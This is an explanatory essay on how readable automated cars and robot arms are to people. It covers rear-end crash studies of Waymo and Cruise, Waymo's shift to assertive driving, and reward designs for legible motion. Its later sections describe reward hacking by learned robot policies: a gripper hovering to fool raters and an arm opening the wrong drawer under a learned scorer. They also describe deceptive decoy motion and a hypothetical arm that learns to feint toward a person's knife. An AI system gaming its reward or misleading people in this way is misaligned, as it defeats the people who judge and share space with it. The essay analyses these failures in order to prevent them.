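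This record provides little evidence about machines that move faster than people expect, because automated cars had a reputation for excess caution. They are also a poor example of pure reward maximisers. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* defines good driving as driving that meets society's expectations of custom and courtesy as well as safety. Crashes are an imperfect measure of misreading, too. Most drivers who misjudge the car ahead brake in time, so their mistakes don't appear in crash statistics, and a driver looking at a phone can hit a car that did nothing unusual.

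### Hit while standing still

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars to report every collision, however slight. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, analysed the reports up to March 2020. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. The figure for human-driven cars comes from a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014, so it also includes minor bumps not reported to the police. In 18 of the 122 rear hits on test cars, a human had taken over just before the impact, and excluding those lowers the rate to 14.5 per million miles.

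The gap narrows in comparable surroundings. Human-driven cars were hit 6.6 times per million miles in dense urban areas and 7.6 times in business and industrial areas. Waymo tested mainly along commercial roads in suburban Mountain View, and its cars were hit 10.4 times per million miles. That is about 1.4 times the human rate for business areas, but a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.95 to 2, so the difference could be due to chance. Cruise tested mainly in central San Francisco, and its cars were hit 43.6 times per million miles, far above the human rate for urban areas. However, that human rate is based on only about five crashes, and central San Francisco may be much busier than the places where those crashes happened.

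Goodall also found that drivers hit stopped test cars 8.9 times per million miles and moving ones 8.4 times, compared with 0.6 and 3.0 for human-driven cars. The excess was therefore much larger for stopped cars. Goodall concludes that if the test cars' behaviour contributed to the crashes, the cause was more likely when and where they stopped than how hard they braked.

The combined figures hide a difference between the companies. Waymo's cars were stationary in 79% of their rear hits, but Cruise's in only 30%. Applying those shares to each company's overall rate gives these approximate figures:

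| Rear hits per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, mostly suburban commercial roads | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Cruise, mostly central San Francisco | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |

Waymo's figures fit Goodall's explanation well. Other drivers hit its moving cars less often than they hit human-driven ones, but hit its stopped cars more than four times as often. Cruise's cars were also hit at a high rate while moving, so unexpected braking remains a possible explanation for those collisions.

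Journalists had noticed that automated cars came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right at a red light, where many people only slow down. Many of the test cars were turning right when another vehicle hit them, although Goodall had no figures for human drivers making the same turn. The full stop is legal, but a driver behind who expects the car to roll through the turn may already be looking left for a gap in the traffic. If that driver is moving at 2 metres a second and is 2 metres behind the car when it stops, they have one second to look back and brake.

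### Fewer hits in the later figures

A July 2026 study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, seems to reverse the result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 times for human-driven cars. Waymo's rate is 40% lower (ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.35 to 1.03), but it is based on only 13 crashes, and the data do not quite rule out equal rates.

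The rates in the two studies differ so much mainly because the studies count different things. Goodall included every contact, while Teoh and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with police records. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The counting rule also affects the rates for human drivers, which are 3.6 in one study and 0.43 in the other. That eightfold difference is too large to be explained by people getting better at avoiding the car in front.

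Records of human drivers' crashes are also incomplete. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that about half of all crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, in some cases because people want to avoid a higher insurance premium. An automated car can also carry expensive sensors that a light bump destroys, so a damage threshold in dollars would make its crashes look worse. Teoh and colleagues tried to allow for both problems by asking what a reasonable person would have reported if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. These were judgement calls, and each needed the agreement of at least two of the three researchers.

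The two studies also covered different cars and roads. Goodall's sample consisted of test cars from many companies, usually with a human ready to take over, whereas the later study's comparison covers only driverless Waymos. It excludes freeways, where they did not yet operate, and its human drivers covered whole urban areas, while the Waymos drove in only parts of them. Waymo's driving may also have improved between the two periods, but the figures do not isolate that effect from the other changes.

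The police-report test also excludes many of the collisions most relevant to Goodall's explanation. Only 14% of the reported crashes passed the test when the automated car was stationary, compared with 43% when it was travelling at 11 to 24 miles an hour. Waymo's cars could therefore still be bumped lightly at stop signs unusually often while having fewer serious rear-end collisions than human-driven cars. The two studies are compatible if drivers often misjudge the stops but usually brake enough to avoid much damage.

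Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars showed a smaller reduction in being hit from behind than in other crashes. They drove into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and their overall crash rate was 68% lower. The company's own figures to June 2026 show a similar pattern. Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had about 169 over the same distance. That 48% reduction is the smallest for any type of injury crash it lists, although the category includes both crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle and crashes in which it was hit. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front by detecting it and braking in time, but it depends on the driver behind to do the same, so the smaller reduction need not mean that people misread the cars.

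### Why 48 out of 78 is not a rate

Most serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars still happen when another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and 48 of them (62%) happened this way.

Crashes of this kind can make up a share this large even when they are rare, because the share also depends on the number of other crashes. In the IIHS figures, for example, hits from behind in two-vehicle crashes made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, yet they happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile. Their share was higher because the difference between Waymo and human drivers was even larger for other crashes. Understanding AI estimates the distance driven at 100 million miles or more, so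 the 48 crashes amount to at most about half a crash per million miles. Without a human rate for the same kind of crash, this figure does not show whether people hit Waymos unusually often.

The circumstances of the crashes are better evidence about misreading than the total. Twenty-four of the 48 cars were waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, 13 were moving, and six were giving way. Four had stopped for a passenger, and the last was in a line of stationary cars that another driver hit at high speed. Most people expect a car to stand still at a red light, so inattention probably explains many of these crashes better than surprise does. Misreading is more plausible in other cases. One Waymo stopped because it had detected a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights.

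When Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, the mistake was usually too much caution or a stop in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, although it was not cleared for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres past an entrance ramp. Over the next two minutes, four vehicles steered round it. A fifth, trying to do the same, collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers reported back pain.

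Nothing touched the Waymo, so this crash would not count in the company's comparison with human drivers, which covers only surface streets and includes only crashes involving contact with its car. The rule is even-handed, because the human figures also leave out vehicles that nobody touched. But a car that causes others to swerve into each other can do harm that is not counted in its crash rate.

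Understanding AI also asked the law professor Bryant Walker Smith about a Waymo that another vehicle hit in a no-stopping zone. He suggested judging the car by whether it was allowed to stop there or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. The driver behind is more likely to rely on what taxis usually do.

### From polite to assertive

By June 2025, Waymo had begun making its cars drive more like people. The San Francisco news site SFist described cars that started rolling towards a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, argued that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers. He also said the company's data showed the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen those data.

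Katherine Bindley of the *Wall Street Journal* described the change in a December 2025 radio interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*. When a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo used to let the other driver go. Now it is more likely to go first if it arrives first. Waymo told her that cars that are too passive can disrupt traffic. Human Progress' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, which quotes her newspaper's report, gives the example of a passenger who sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, said the company needed more assertive cars to expand in San Francisco.

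People also reported manoeuvres that were hard to defend. Bindley mentioned lane changes without a signal and an illegal U-turn in front of police who were looking for drunk drivers. Joe Wilkins, writing for *Futurism*, also listed aggressive lane changes and running red lights. Waymo said it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and had not intended them to bend any. These reports don't establish that the new programming caused each manoeuvre, since a car can also make an illegal turn because it missed a sign.

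Margines's argument is convincing for the four-way stop. A car that takes its turn promptly settles who goes first, much as the hallway robot helped people by committing early to a side. The argument is less convincing for lane changes. A car that changes lanes without signalling is behaving as many people do, but a driver in the next lane loses the clearest sign of what it is about to do.

Waymo's framework for good driving helps to explain the complaints. It distinguishes what drivers ought to do from what others anticipate they will do, based on past behaviour. A pedestrian may anticipate a rolling start at a crosswalk and still think no car should do it, so a complaint doesn't necessarily mean that the pedestrian mispredicted the car.

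The crash figures do not settle whether assertive cars are easier to predict. The IIHS study ends in 2024, before the change. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026, and more than half of the miles they cover date from after September 2025, when the change was already under way. They still show 82% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, so a large rise in such crashes is unlikely. But they combine both styles of driving and cannot show how often other drivers had to brake or swerve because a car surprised them.

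The cars also did not become assertive in every situation. The freeway stop near the Golden Gate Bridge happened after the change, as did an incident in Miami in March 2026. According to a passenger, a Waymo there reached the edge of its permitted area, braked abruptly and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes. A car that drives assertively until it suddenly stops may be harder to anticipate than one that is always timid, because the drivers behind it have had no reason to leave extra room.

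### Taking advantage of a car that gives way

People who read a cautious car correctly can also cause trouble for it. Bindley said that at a four-way stop, the old Waymos "will always let you go", and a driver who knows this can go first every time. SFist mentions pranksters who put orange cones on the cars' bonnets. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, an SUV cut in front of a Waymo, waited for it to stop and reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose.

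These anecdotes don't show how common such behaviour is, but we can calculate the incentive with the same rule used to decide when to let a robot carry a glass. Suppose a driver saves 3 seconds by going first and considers a near miss as bad as losing 60 seconds. Going first is worthwhile if the other car gives way more than about 95% of the time, because $60/(3+60) \approx 0.95$. Against a car that gives way 99% of the time, the driver gains the equivalent of 2.4 seconds on average. Against a human driver who gives way only half the time, the driver loses the equivalent of 28.5 seconds on average.

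A software update can suddenly turn that habit into a mistake. If the car now gives way 70% of the time, a driver who still expects it to behave as it did before the update loses the equivalent of 16 seconds on average at each such meeting. The car looks the same, so the driver may learn of the change only when both cars pull out at once. The driver now over-trusts the car, although their trust was well calibrated until the update.

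People who live with a robot arm that always stops for a hand could learn the same habit, reaching across its path whenever they like and delaying it each time. Retraining the arm on a reward that penalises delay could then make it stop later or less often, while people went on reaching as before.

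## How can a learned reward keep a robot readable?

When engineers reward a robot arm only for finishing quickly, nothing in the reward favours motion that people can read. The engineers can add a term for readability, train the policy to stay close to recorded human movement, or leave the motion unchanged and announce it with a light or a spoken phrase.

### Putting a price on clarity

A reward that includes readability could take this form:

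$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{task}} - c\,T + w_L\,L(\xi) + w_P \log p_H(\xi \mid G)\big]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for doing the task, $T$ is the duration and $c$ is the penalty per second. $L(\xi)$ is the legibility of path $\xi$, and $p_H(\xi \mid G)$ is how probable the path seems to a person who knows the goal $G$. The weights $w_L$ and $w_P$ set how much legibility and predictability count. In a hallway, $G$ can stand for the side on which the robot will pass instead of its destination, as it did for some of the controllers Goyal and colleagues tested.

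The two glasses from the earlier example show how the weights act. Suppose the hand moves at 50 centimetres a second, $c$ is 1, and $L$ is the observer's belief in the right glass when the hand has come 10 centimetres forward. With $w_P$ at zero, the best of six paths depends on $w_L$:

| Distance to the side at that point | Extra time | Belief in the right glass | Best path when $w_L$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
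| 2.5 cm (straight path) | 0 | 0.69 | below 0.05 |
| 5 cm | 0.007 s | 0.83 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| 7.5 cm | 0.027 s | 0.91 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| 10 cm | 0.058 s | 0.95 | 0.70 to 2.6 |
| 15 cm | 0.144 s | 0.987 | 2.6 to 12.8 |
| 20 cm | 0.255 s | 0.996 | above 12.8 |

With a weight of 1, the designer would accept a delay of a tenth of a second to raise the observer's belief by 0.1. The first gains add little delay. Moving the hand 2.5 centimetres further out raises the belief from 0.69 to 0.83 and adds 7 milliseconds, whereas the last step in the table raises it by less than 0.01 and adds 111 milliseconds.

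If $w_L$ is 1 and the designer raises $w_P$ from 0 to 0.1, the best path moves in from 10 centimetres to 7.5. In this example the predictability term works like a heavier penalty on time, because the observer expects the shortest path, which is also the fastest. For an arm that is fastest when it swings its elbow wide, predictability and speed would favour different paths.

In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) tested a legibility term on a simulated agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent had to walk through tunnels, avoid obstacles and keep to cells of one colour. They added $\alpha \log P(\pi \mid s, a)$ to the value of each action $a$ in situation $s$, where $P(\pi \mid s, a)$ is the observer's belief that the agent is following its actual policy $\pi$ rather than one for another colour. With $\alpha = 1$, the legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.48 and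 the success rate fell from 99% to 95%. With $\alpha = 5$, legibility reached only 0.51 and success fell to 87%. The observer was a copy of the agent's own model, so these scores do not show whether a person would have recognised the colour sooner.

The joystick experiments in *Legible Shared Autonomy* involved people. In the simulation, they rated how intuitive the robot was at 3.9 out of 10 when the weight on clarity was 0, 6.7 when it was 5 and 8.4 when it was 10. Ratings of how well they collaborated with it rose from 4.3 to 7.0 at a weight of 5 and stayed at 7.0 at a weight of 10. At the highest weight, some people found the robot too assertive, although they could tell what it was doing.

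*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) notes that a planner can keep raising legibility as long as it accepts less efficient plans, so designers almost always need to balance the two. The agent in *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) is at one extreme, maximising a "legible reward" in place of the task reward. A designer who finds it hard to weight legibility against task performance can instead set a minimum for task performance and make the motion as clear as that allows.

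In *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments*, Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan (2026) used such a constraint to show what a robot would not do. Thirty people watched simulated robots, sent by an unknown person, cross a room that held a valuable item, and could stop any robot they thought might do harm. One robot took the best route for its task, and 13% of people stopped it. Another kept visibly away from the item, and 7% stopped it. The third first cut off its own access to the item, for example by closing a door, and 27% stopped it.

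All three robots were meant to avoid the item, so these corrections were unnecessary. Rani and colleagues suggest that people stopped the third robot because it had to go near the item first. The percentages represent only four, two and eight people, but they show how a precaution can look like a threat. People rated the robot that kept away from the item as more predictable than the other two, though overall trust did not differ significantly.

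### Keeping close to recordings of people

Another approach rewards the robot for moving as people do, so it needs no model of the observer. In 2021, Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced adversarial motion priors for animated characters. One network learns to distinguish recorded human motion from the policy's motion, and the policy receives extra reward for motion that the network classes as human. In human-regularised self-play, which researchers have used for games and simulated driving, agents practise with copies of themselves but are penalised for departing from a policy that imitates people.

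The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that imitates people, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi_\beta(\xi) \propto \pi_0(\xi)\, e^{r(\xi)/\beta}$$

Suppose people swing an elbow wide in 5% of reaches, and that doing so adds 0.1 to the robot's reward. The trained robot does it in 13% of reaches when $\beta = 0.1$ and in 89% when $\beta = 0.02$. In the formula, a movement that people never make keeps a probability of zero, however large its reward. A real network gives such movements a small probability, which can grow if the penalty is weak.

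Imitating people also preserves the ambiguity of their movements. A person reaching for one of two neighbouring glasses takes the straight path, which at first could lead to either glass, so a policy held close to human data will take it too. If the recordings come from slow teleoperation, the penalty for departing from them keeps the robot as slow as the equipment.

The overall distance from the human policy also doesn't show which behaviour has changed. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared robot policies trained on different rewards. Some learned to act on the wrong object much more often and others did not, but they ended up about equally far from the policy they started from. Training more gently only slowed the change. A policy could likewise stay close to human motion on average while learning one reach that people misread.

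### Copying only the timing

Engineers can also copy only the tempo of human movement. In *EgoSpeedUp*, Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026) used 80 slow teleoperated demonstrations and 40 videos of people working by hand for each of two tasks. They split every recording into four phases, from approach to release. For each phase, they divided the robot's number of recorded steps by the person's, averaged this ratio over the 40 videos, and sped up that phase of the robot's demonstration by the average. They never slowed a phase down. They then trained a policy to imitate the retimed demonstrations.

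| | Original timing | Human-derived timing | Four times faster throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening a rope: successes in 20 | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Straightening a rope: mean time of a success | 14.8 s | 5.6 s | 5.9 s |
| Moving a tower of blocks: successes in 20 | 11 | 17 | 5 |
| Moving a tower of blocks: mean time of a success | 14.5 s | 12.9 s | 4.9 s |

The method made the approach to the rope about six times faster but barely changed the speed of the release. Movement with the tower was about 2 times faster at first and 1.2 times faster later, because people also move a wobbly tower slowly. The gain depended on having many examples. With 5 human videos per task instead of 40, the success rate fell by 22.5 percentage points.

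The policy copies how people speed up and slow down between phases, but its target pace is roughly half theirs. This is because the method compares numbers of steps, and the human videos had about 20 steps a second while the robot's demonstrations had about 10. If a person takes 1 second (20 steps) and the robot takes 6 seconds (60 steps), the method speeds up the robot by a factor of 3, so the target is 2 seconds.

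Oh and colleagues did not test whether onlookers found the timing easier to follow. It might help in a kitchen, since people expect a hand to move quickly towards a glass and slow down near the rim. But timing that suits a task can be unsuitable around bystanders. For example, people straighten a rope with a quick swing, and a robot arm that does the same next to someone's face may startle them. The robot would also lose this timing if it were later trained on a reward that penalises time, unless the reward also penalised departures from the timing.

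### Being clear only when it matters

A diffusion model generates a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, and an extra input can steer the movement towards a particular style. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, that input is a number from −1 to 1. At 1 the simulated arm's path is as legible as possible, at 0 it is predictable, and at −1 it is as ambiguous as possible.

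Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, automated the choice between legible and efficient motion. They trained a diffusion model on 200 computer-generated paths for each task, froze it, and added two small networks, one trained on the most legible fifth of the paths and the other on the most efficient fifth. Before the robot moves, a geometric test checks whether another possible goal lies inside an ellipse around its route. The robot uses the legible style if one does and the efficient style otherwise.

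In simulated reaches for one of two blocks, one score measured how far the path stayed from the wrong block, and another measured how short the path was. Both scores run roughly from 0 to 1.

| | Blocks easy to confuse: separation | Blocks easy to confuse: efficiency | Goal already clear: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Always legible | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
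| Legible only when needed | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

Every method reached the right block in more than 98% of attempts, though no onlookers took part. Switching styles avoids most of the needless exaggeration when the target of a reach is already obvious, but the paths can be no clearer than the clearest ones in the training data. On a physical arm, the model needed about five seconds to generate a movement, which is much too long to respond to a hand that enters the arm's path.

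The ellipse contains objects but does not account for the person watching. A visitor at the table needs exaggerated motion to tell which glass the robot is reaching for, but the user who asked for the left one does not. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a rule that does take people into account. The robot favours predictable motion when it is unsure how a person will move, and speed when it is more certain and has enough room.

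### Lights, words and sounds

Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, compared motion with more direct signals. They showed 210 people short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, in situations such as turning or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. The participants then predicted what it would do next by choosing from six answers.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
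| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance. Body movement tripled their accuracy but made them slightly less confident than with no signal. People were no more accurate with combined signals than with a single direct signal, and differences in trust were not significant.

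Direct signals have a practical advantage over readability terms, because engineers can add them without lengthening the robot's path or retraining the robot. But the videos favoured these signals, because the text was enlarged, it named the action in words like "turning left", and viewers had nothing else to look at. A man who is watching his knife would miss a line of text, though he might hear a phrase. If it takes a second to say "reaching behind you" and the arm covers half a metre in half a second, the robot must either speak before the arm is due to move or delay the movement.

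A signal also needs to match the robot's movement. Some videos showed contradictory signals, such as text announcing a right turn while the body leaned left. People were no less confident in their predictions than when there was no signal. A "yielding" light on an arm that does not yield could therefore mislead people without making them suspicious. Pagliarani and colleagues want people to be able to predict the robot mainly from its motion, with other cues clearing up what remains ambiguous.

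### What a rater sees

Engineers could avoid writing any of these terms by hand if they learned the reward from people. Raters typically watch two clips and choose the better one, and a network $R$ is fitted so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

A reward learned this way can capture things that are hard to specify, such as a jerky wrist or an elbow at an odd angle. But it reflects only what raters could judge from the clips. They see the arm from one angle, usually know its task, and never have their own hands in its way. Someone who has read "fetch the left glass" can judge whether the reach looks natural, but not how soon a visitor would have recognised the goal. To measure that, engineers would have to hide the instruction, stop the clip partway and ask which glass the arm is going for. Even then, raters watching a screen would not flinch at an arm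 moving at 2 metres a second, as they might if they were near it in a kitchen.

In 2017, researchers used human judgements of video clips to train a simulated gripper to grasp an object. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the gripper learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved that particular problem by adding visual cues that helped raters judge depth.

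Since then, engineers have begun to replace human raters with networks that score a robot's attempts from camera images. Luo and colleagues found that these networks can also reward the wrong thing, even while the robot improves. They asked a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers and trained it on scores from Robometer, one such network. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it failed by opening the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. When they trained it on the simulator's own record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. They then tried the policies on a real arm:

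| Training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's scores, corrected | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Most other failures made no progress and scored about 0.18. Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, 14% opened the wrong drawer and 69% failed in other ways. If we assume that all attempts of one kind have the same score, the formula for a policy held close to its starting point, with $\beta = 0.5$, gives new shares of 30%, 23% and 47%. Training on these scores makes any outcome that scores above the average of all attempts more common, even if success scores higher.

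To correct the scores, Luo and colleagues copied the final scene of each attempt, put every object the instruction did not name back in its place, and had Robometer score the new images. Attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer then scored 0.19 on average, below the 0.27 average for all attempts. They also propose that, before training, engineers run the untrained policy, label its failures and check whether any harmful kind scores above the attempts it could replace. This check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

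Engineers could use the same check for readability, although Luo and colleagues did not try this. The engineers would film the starting policy's reaches and ask onlookers to predict each one. If the reaches that people misread score above average, perhaps because they are quick and smooth, training will probably make them more common.

### When the robot only satisfies the model

A hand-written observer model can fail in the same way as a learned reward. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) gives an example in which a simulated agent walks through corridors that are mostly hidden from the observer. The agent meets the predictability objective because the observer keeps correctly predicting that it will go down, even though the observer is wrong about which part of the building it is in. The researchers had to add a penalty that is infinite if the agent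 goes on like this forever.

Testing the robot with the same observer model used to train it would hide such failures. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for instance, scores legibility using a model of an observer who expects the shortest path. A policy trained on that score would score well even if people expected something else. Wallkotter and colleagues avoided this problem by testing legibility scores on movements generated without using any of those scores.

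The mathematics of legibility can also produce motion that is meant to mislead. Yammanuru and colleagues replace the true goal in the legibility formula with a decoy $G_D$:

$$\text{maximise } \frac{\int_0^T P(G_D \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt}$$

Yammanuru and colleagues describe deceptive motion in which the robot heads clearly for a decoy and turns to its real goal late. They also summarise earlier work by Dragan and colleagues on two other kinds, in which the robot makes all goals look equally likely or keeps switching the goal it seems to pursue. Yammanuru and colleagues have in mind uses such as military operations, where a robot may need to be clear to some observers and not to others.

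A household robot could learn misleading motion even if no designer wanted it. Suppose the robot is reaching for a glass, its reward penalises delay, and a man nearby pulls his hand back whenever the arm seems to be heading for his knife. Feinting towards the knife would then clear the way to the glass sooner, and a policy that practised around people could learn to do it. A legibility term in the reward would penalise the feint, because it lowers the man's belief that the robot is reaching for the glass.

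A reward term for readable motion does not correct a wrong goal. If someone asks a robot arm to open the middle drawer and it reaches for the upper one, its motion can still show clearly where it is heading. This may help the person who asked, because they can see the mistake in time to stop the arm. A bystander who did not hear the request has no reason to suspect a mistake.

### Testing an assistant around people

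Pagliarani and colleagues propose measuring what people do around a robot as well as how they rate it. Their measures include how accurately people anticipate its movements, how often it surprises them, how often they intervene, and whether they pull back to protect themselves. For an arm that fetches things in a kitchen, an evaluation could look like this:

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
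| Prediction accuracy | Ask people who know the goal to predict the path, and people who do not to name the goal as soon as they can |
| Surprise | Ask for a rating after the reach, and count flinches and withdrawn hands on video |
| Missed corrections | Count the failures that people had time to prevent but did not |
| Unnecessary corrections | Count the attempts that people stopped but that would have succeeded |
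| Abrupt events | Record every lunge, hard stop and sudden change of direction, and report them separately from the averages |

A single intervention rate would not be enough, because it counts justified and mistaken stops alike. To tell them apart, evaluators could save the robot's state whenever someone stops it, then finish the attempt later with a dummy in the person's place.

Pagliarani and colleagues suggest using people's own demonstrations to estimate what they expect, then lowering the probability of movements that make them step in. A needless correction would distort a reward learned for the task, but in a model of predictability it can be useful evidence that a movement alarmed someone. That evidence is ambiguous, since the person may have expected the path and feared for the glass, so evaluators should ask why they stepped in.

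Measuring rare events takes far more trials than experiments in this field usually include. To be 95% confident that an arm lunges in fewer than one reach in 1,000, evaluators would have to see about 3,000 reaches in a row without a lunge. Even at one lunge per 1,000 reaches, an arm that makes 100 reaches a day would lunge about every ten days. Most of the trials can run without people nearby, as long as sensors record the arm's speed and acceleration and the test includes blocked cameras, delays and people who move unexpectedly.

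Readability to bystanders should be tested separately, with participants who get no instructions, stand where a visitor would and have something else to do. They should not be the people whose ratings trained the reward, or the test would partly measure how well the robot had learned those raters' tastes. The arm should move at the speed its owner will see, because someone who predicts a reach correctly at 5 centimetres a second may not have time to do so at 2 metres a second. *Legible Shared Autonomy* did not pause its physical arm midway to question people, since that would have disrupted the interaction and could have been unsafe. If people call out the goal while the arm keeps moving, the test needs no pause and can also measure how long they take.

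Pagliarani and colleagues want evaluations to cover repeated use, because people's expectations change more slowly than a learned policy can. An owner who has shared a kitchen with a robot arm for three months predicts its movements from that experience. The relevant test for that owner is one run after an update, with people who know how the arm used to move.
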